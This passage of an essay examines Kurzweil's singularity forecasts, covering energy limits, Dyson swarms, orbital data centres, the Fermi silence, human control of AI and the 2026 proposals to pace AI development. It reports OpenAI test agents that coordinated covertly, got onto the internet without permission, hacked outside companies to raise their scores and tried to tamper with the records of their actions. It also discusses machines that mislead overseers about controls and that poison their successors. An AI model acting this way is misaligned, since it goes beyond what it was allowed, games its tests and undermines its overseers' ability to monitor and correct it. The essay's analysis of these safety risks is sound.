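At room temperature, the Sun's whole output could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. Kurzweil's forecasts exceed that rate this century. He puts all human thinking at 10^26 calculations per second and expects machines to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful by 2100, which means at least 10^50 calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, this would take the power of more than 700 Suns. His curve for $1,000 of computing reaches 2 × 10^58 calculations per second in 2100, and running that $1,000 of hardware would take more power than the whole Milky Way emits.

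Reversible computing might avoid the limit, and in his 2005 book Kurzweil relied on it for his later forecasts. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it erases very little. It still has to erase bits when it corrects errors, and it has to run slowly to waste little energy. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Working at a lower temperature also helps, because erasing a bit then takes less energy. But a swarm can lose heat only by radiation, and halving its temperature cuts the radiation per square metre 16-fold, so it needs 16 times the area and has to be four times as wide. The table assumes that the swarm completely surrounds the Sun and radiates from its outer side. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

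| Temperature | Distance from the Sun | Bits erased per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 393 K | 1 | 1.0 × 10^47 | 17 minutes |
| 278 K | 2 | 1.4 × 10^47 | 33 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 4.0 × 10^47 | 4 hours |
| 30 K | 172 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 2 days |

The signal delays in the last column affect what kind of mind the swarm could support. In Dyson's version (second row), a signal takes more than an hour to cross the swarm and return. A processor running at a billion steps a second would complete about four trillion steps while waiting for a reply. The swarm would therefore suit a vast number of separate minds, each in a small region, or calculations that divide into independent parts. A single mind spread across the whole swarm would take hours or days to have a thought that involved all of it.

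Wright describes a proposal by Robert Bradbury called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. It consists of swarms nested one inside another, each running on the heat from the one inside it. This would get more computing out of the same light, but messages would still take as long to cross it.

### Data centres in orbit

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and satellites, for permission to put a million data-centre satellites in orbit. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC approved the plan, called Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX has said it could start launching in 2028. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that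 the first satellite must be in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040.

According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and use up to 250 kilowatts. A million of them would use up to 250 billion watts, which is extraordinary for data centres but only 1.3 per cent of humanity's present energy use and less than a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Starmind would complete about one fifty-fifth of the first of the 44 doublings.

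Cooling is harder in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Szondy reports that each satellite would pump liquid through 110 square metres of radiators. If both faces radiate freely, the radiators must be at about 100°C to get rid of 250 kilowatts. At 60°C they could remove only about 150 kilowatts. Running continuously at full power would therefore need either very hot radiators or larger ones.

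The cost depends mainly on launch prices. SpaceX's satellites have no published weight, but if they weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, or five tonnes each, the constellation would weigh five million tonnes. Launching it would cost $7.5 trillion at $1,500 a kilogram, near the bottom of today's price range, or $1 trillion at $200 a kilogram. With 100 tonnes per flight, SpaceX would need 50,000 flights, or about 11 a day from the start of 2028 to the deadline. If the satellites lasted five years, it would also have to replace 200,000 of them every year.

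When Google announced its own project, Suncatcher, in November 2025, it estimated that launch prices might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. By its estimate, putting a data centre in orbit would then cost about as much per kilowatt as the electricity for one on the ground. The example above roughly supports this. At $200 a kilogram, launching one kilowatt of satellite costs $4,000, or $800 a year over its five-year life. A kilowatt of electricity on the ground costs about $600 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $1,500 a kilogram, the launch alone costs $6,000 a year.

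Suncatcher is much smaller than Starmind. Google described a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre, connected by lasers. The satellites would orbit in nearly constant sunlight, where a solar panel can produce up to eight times as much energy as on Earth. Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam, and they survived a much larger dose of radiation than it expects them to receive in five years. When it announced the project, Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

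The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed Starmind, and that the objections included the risk of collisions and of debris hurting people on the ground. Crowding limits how far the approach can grow, as does the small share of sunlight that passes near the Earth. A complete shell of satellites around the Earth at Starmind's greatest height, about 1,000 kilometres, would catch less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Capturing the rest would require collectors in orbit around the Sun, which neither company has proposed to build.

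### What the silent sky implies

Kurzweil argues that if civilisations like ours soon capture the energy of their stars, older ones should have done so already. He makes this point against SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whose supporters think millions of civilisations have developed radio. If so, some would be millions of years ahead of us, and by his timetable each of those would have reached Type II within two centuries and begun spreading at nearly the speed of light. We see no sign of them, so he concludes that they do not exist and that "we are in the lead".

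He considers two other explanations. Other civilisations' signals may not have reached us yet, in which case SETI will fail anyway. Or the civilisations may be hiding, but he finds it odd that millions of them would all make the same choice.

Kurzweil was writing about radio searches, which could miss a civilisation that does not transmit. He notes that the most sensitive radio survey of the time had covered only 500 star systems. Dyson's infrared glow is a better test, because a civilisation that uses a star's energy must give off the heat whether or not it wants to be noticed.

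The infrared searches have found no convincing swarm. One search in Wright's review found no good candidates among 384 nearby Sun-like stars. In *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), Richard Carrigan used data from an infrared satellite that could have detected a complete sphere as bright as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a range that includes around a million Sun-like stars. His few best candidates were probably distant red giants. In 2024 the Project Hephaistos team checked about five million stars for partial swarms and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty background galaxies were producing the extra infrared light.

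Searches of whole galaxies have also failed to find a good candidate for a Type III civilisation. But a swarm covering a small part of a star is hard to distinguish from dust, and abandoned swarms might not last. Goodwin (2025), in *Dyson Spheres (New Scientist 17.5.25)*, summarises a report that collisions would destroy an unmanaged swarm within about a million years, a short time in a galaxy's history.

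Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations make it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. They estimate that sending self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output, if each probe's payload weighed 30 grams. Civilisations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Either no civilisation in those galaxies did so, or some came and left no visible trace.

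The silence also counts against Kurzweil's timetable. Suppose civilisations are either common or rare, and either usually expand to use their stars or usually do not, with all four combinations equally likely. An empty sky rules out the combination in which civilisations are common and usually expand, so the other three rise from a probability of one quarter to one third each. The probability that civilisations are rare then rises from a half to two thirds, which supports Kurzweil's conclusion that they are rare, but the probability that they usually expand falls from a half to one third. He avoids this second result only by being almost certain of his growth model before considering the silence.

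Civilisations might fail to expand because it is too difficult or because they do not want to. Armstrong and Sandberg raise a more worrying possibility, that intelligent life tends to destroy itself before it can spread.

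## Whether people would stay in control

The argument concludes that people would merge with machines, live longer and gain stellar energy. Its six steps leave out a premise this conclusion needs, that the machines would use their abilities for human purposes. Without that premise, the machines could replace their makers and still surround a star with collectors.

### Good's condition

Good stated that premise openly in 1965, when he required the first ultraintelligent machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who leave out this condition usually also leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

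In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

The condition is hard to meet because the machine has to know how people could control it and tell them truthfully, and they have to be able to check the answer. A machine whose aims differed from theirs would have a reason to recommend controls that don't work. Its designers would therefore have to make it docile before they could rely on its advice about how to keep it that way.

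Good's sentence also covers only the first machine, but the loop produces a long series. Suppose 49 steps, each improving the machines by 10 per cent, make them a hundred times as capable, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of producing a machine that escapes control. The chance that all 49 machines stay under control is 0.99^49, or about 61 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk at each step would have to be below about 1 in 4,900. People might improve these odds by catching and correcting a bad successor, but they would have less time to do so as the generations got shorter.

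### Joy's case for giving up some research

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, because he found them believable. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time. He thought it would then be a small step from an intelligent robot to one that made improved copies of itself.

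Self-replication worried him most. An engineered virus, nanobot or robot could multiply, while a nuclear bomb explodes only once. A small group might need only the knowledge to make one of these, without the rare materials and large facilities that a nuclear bomb requires.

Joy also described how people could lose control without any accident or rebellion. He took the idea from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had quoted in a book. In this scenario, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for anyone to run without them, and switching them off would amount to suicide. Moravec had suggested an economic version, in which robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live, unless governments tax the robots to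 support people.

Joy rejected technical defences. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, an approach he called relinquishment.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. This is weaker support than he suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Germ weapons also have almost no commercial use, so countries gave up little by renouncing them. Joy accepted that robotics and genetics would be harder to police, since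 inspectors would have to tell forbidden from legitimate work inside private companies. He called for new ways to protect trade secrets during inspections, and for scientists willing to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

### Kurzweil's reply

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, and said he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were a century away. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from many separate projects to make things smaller, so there is no single programme to stop. A ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He also asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the science. Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish,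 the Future* (2000), also called Joy's proposal unrealistic.

Kurzweil preferred narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a replicator has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He argued that defences can keep up, noting that computer viruses had done little damage compared with the benefits of computers.

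These safeguards work best against AI systems less capable than their guards. A secure server, for example, is a much weaker barrier to an AI that can break into servers. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

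Kurzweil did not expect people to keep control in the ordinary sense. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that it was an illusion to think people could pull the plug. This did not trouble him, because he thought the new intelligence would derive from human designs, so civilisation would "remain human". He expected superhuman minds to behave like "transcendent servants" towards people who chose to stay as they were, using only a trivial part of their power to satisfy those people's wishes.

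Machines made by people may not share human aims. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but they still invented contraception. Similarly, designers choose how to train a machine, but it learns whatever scores well, which may differ from what they wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, which were designed by people and learned from human writing, hacked at least two outside companies in an effort to raise their test score. Kurzweil has a point that such systems absorb a great deal of human culture, and so understand what people value far better than a machine built without it would. But a system can understand people's values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster does. Even fully human aims would not be enough, because some human aims, such as a tyrant's, are harmful.

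He is right that a swarm could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up very little, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. But that does not give a machine a reason to do so. People often fail to save endangered species, even though they could save many for a tiny share of their income.

### Joining the machines

If people cannot control superhuman machines from outside, they might merge with them. At Neuralink's first public presentation, in 2019, Elon Musk said that even a harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link to the brain would give them the option of merging with it. Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that merging was probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict.

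In Musk's version, an enhanced person could compete with a machine. Altman's is more about motive. If the AI is part of the person, it is no longer a separate party whose interests might oppose theirs.

The biological part of such a person would still express only about 10 bits a second. If the machine part starts out equal to the brain and doubles in power every year, as Kurzweil expects, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total power after ten years and a millionth after twenty. If the brain had to approve every decision, the joined mind would lose to machines that did not wait for approval, but if it approved only a few, the machine part would in practice make the rest.

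Defenders can reply that a slow part can govern a fast one by setting its goals. Someone who decides to cross a room leaves control of each muscle to faster circuits, and a company's owners choose its aims without reading every email. This is a good answer on speed, but it assumes that the fast part faithfully pursues the goals it receives, which is Good's condition again, applied to a machine inside the head.

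A machine part with aims of its own could be more dangerous than a separate computer, because an interface that writes to the brain might change what its owner wants. Kurzweil warns in his essay that hackers or governments could use nanobots to influence people's thoughts. The most promising remedy would be for the machine part to start small and learn alongside one brain for years, so that the two developed shared aims. The halves of a brain normally work together in this way, but when surgeons cut the fibres between them to treat epilepsy, a few patients find one hand undoing what the other has done. This suggests that shared aims depend partly on a very close connection. But a company that linked brains to existing AI models would be using machines whose aims had already formed.

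Timing is the hardest objection to answer. Electrode implants are on course to reach a million channels only in about 2078, whereas Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks an AI that can build its own successor will probably exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention, as a more speculative possibility, that AI could speed up the development of interfaces that help people think and coordinate faster. In that case, merging might help to keep people in control later, but the AI that designs the interfaces would have to be safe before anyone could merge with it.

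A successful merger would also protect only those who merged, and they might become the sinister elite that Vinge feared.

### Steering the loop from outside

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, stating that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab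 Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The companies need such tools because of the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3, racing together at 1, racing alone at 4 and slowing down alone at 0. Whatever the other does, each gains by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. If each can check on the other, it can promise to slow down only as long as the other does. A company that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 from then on, which is usually worse than getting 3 every time.

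In September, Chan and colleagues made the case for government action, starting with the possible size of an automated research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that AI agents produce about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. If the agents were as good as expert researchers, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even two million would be far more than any manager could supervise.

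With fewer people involved, mistakes would be harder to notice, and researchers might lose the expertise to recognise them. An AI system with the wrong aims could also "poison" the development of its successors, so Good's condition could fail partway through the series. Even obedient machines could be dangerous, because a company or state with sole access to them might out-plan every court, legislature and rival. Rivals who feared this might attack first.

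Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies, by requiring them to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how those systems are supervised and what has gone wrong. Without such reports, outsiders could miss the start of an intelligence explosion, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Independent inspectors might also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.

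Governments should also prepare to steer or constrain the loop. They could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require risky systems to run on networks cut off from the internet, and arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs. The paper warns that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

The remaining priority is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and legal limits on how governments use AI. Some protections take longer to deploy than software. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

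### Amodei's plan and its opponents

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement by saying that companies should slow down now. Amodei believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

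His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI. Third, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions may make China less willing to join the agreement.

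Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study real cases of deception and unauthorised hacking. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also backed the essay. He said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but would not slow the self-improvement loop, which runs on models inside the laboratories.

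The two governments whose agreement matters most were hostile to the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Kurzweil made a similar point in 2001, when he wrote that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a nation.

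In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, that a White House accord with AI companies has recommended similar measures, and that the US government has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He now proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider system for pacing AI. Any speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed, but the laboratories currently use measures ranging from lines of code to employees' guesses about their own productivity.

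Amodei still rejects a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined, which would remove the worry about authoritarian states. According to thezvi, evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

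### What a delay would cost

Joy wrote that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. But people who might have been saved would die during a delay. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI will one day prevent every death and that slowing down postpones that day. The harm to each person is then their chance of dying during the delay, which sets an upper limit on the harm from slowing down. The table uses typical Western European death rates.

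| Age now | Chance of dying in a one-year delay | In a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 84 | 5.6% | 11% |

A person who cares only about surviving should accept the delay if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than the figure in the table. The thresholds differ about 60-fold between ages 36 and 84, so people who agree about the danger could still reasonably disagree about how fast to proceed. About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year, which puts the worldwide threshold for a one-year delay at about 0.7 percentage points.

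Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". A 40 per cent risk of catastrophe would be consistent with that remark. If a two-year delay lowered the risk to 36 per cent, that reduction would easily justify the delay for someone aged 60, but not for someone aged 84.

A delay would probably lead to far fewer deaths than the table shows. Medicine will not end all deaths on a single day, and existing AI models could go on searching for drugs while companies held back more powerful ones. If the treatments would prevent only a tenth of deaths, each threshold falls by nine-tenths. However, a delay might not reduce the risk at all, and could increase it if less careful developers used the time to catch up.

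People who also count future generations have a much stronger reason to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the enormous number of people who might one day live around other stars. He calculated that reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

For people alive now, the length of the delay matters a great deal. If it lasted until electrode implants reached a million channels, most people who are now over 40 would die before it ended.
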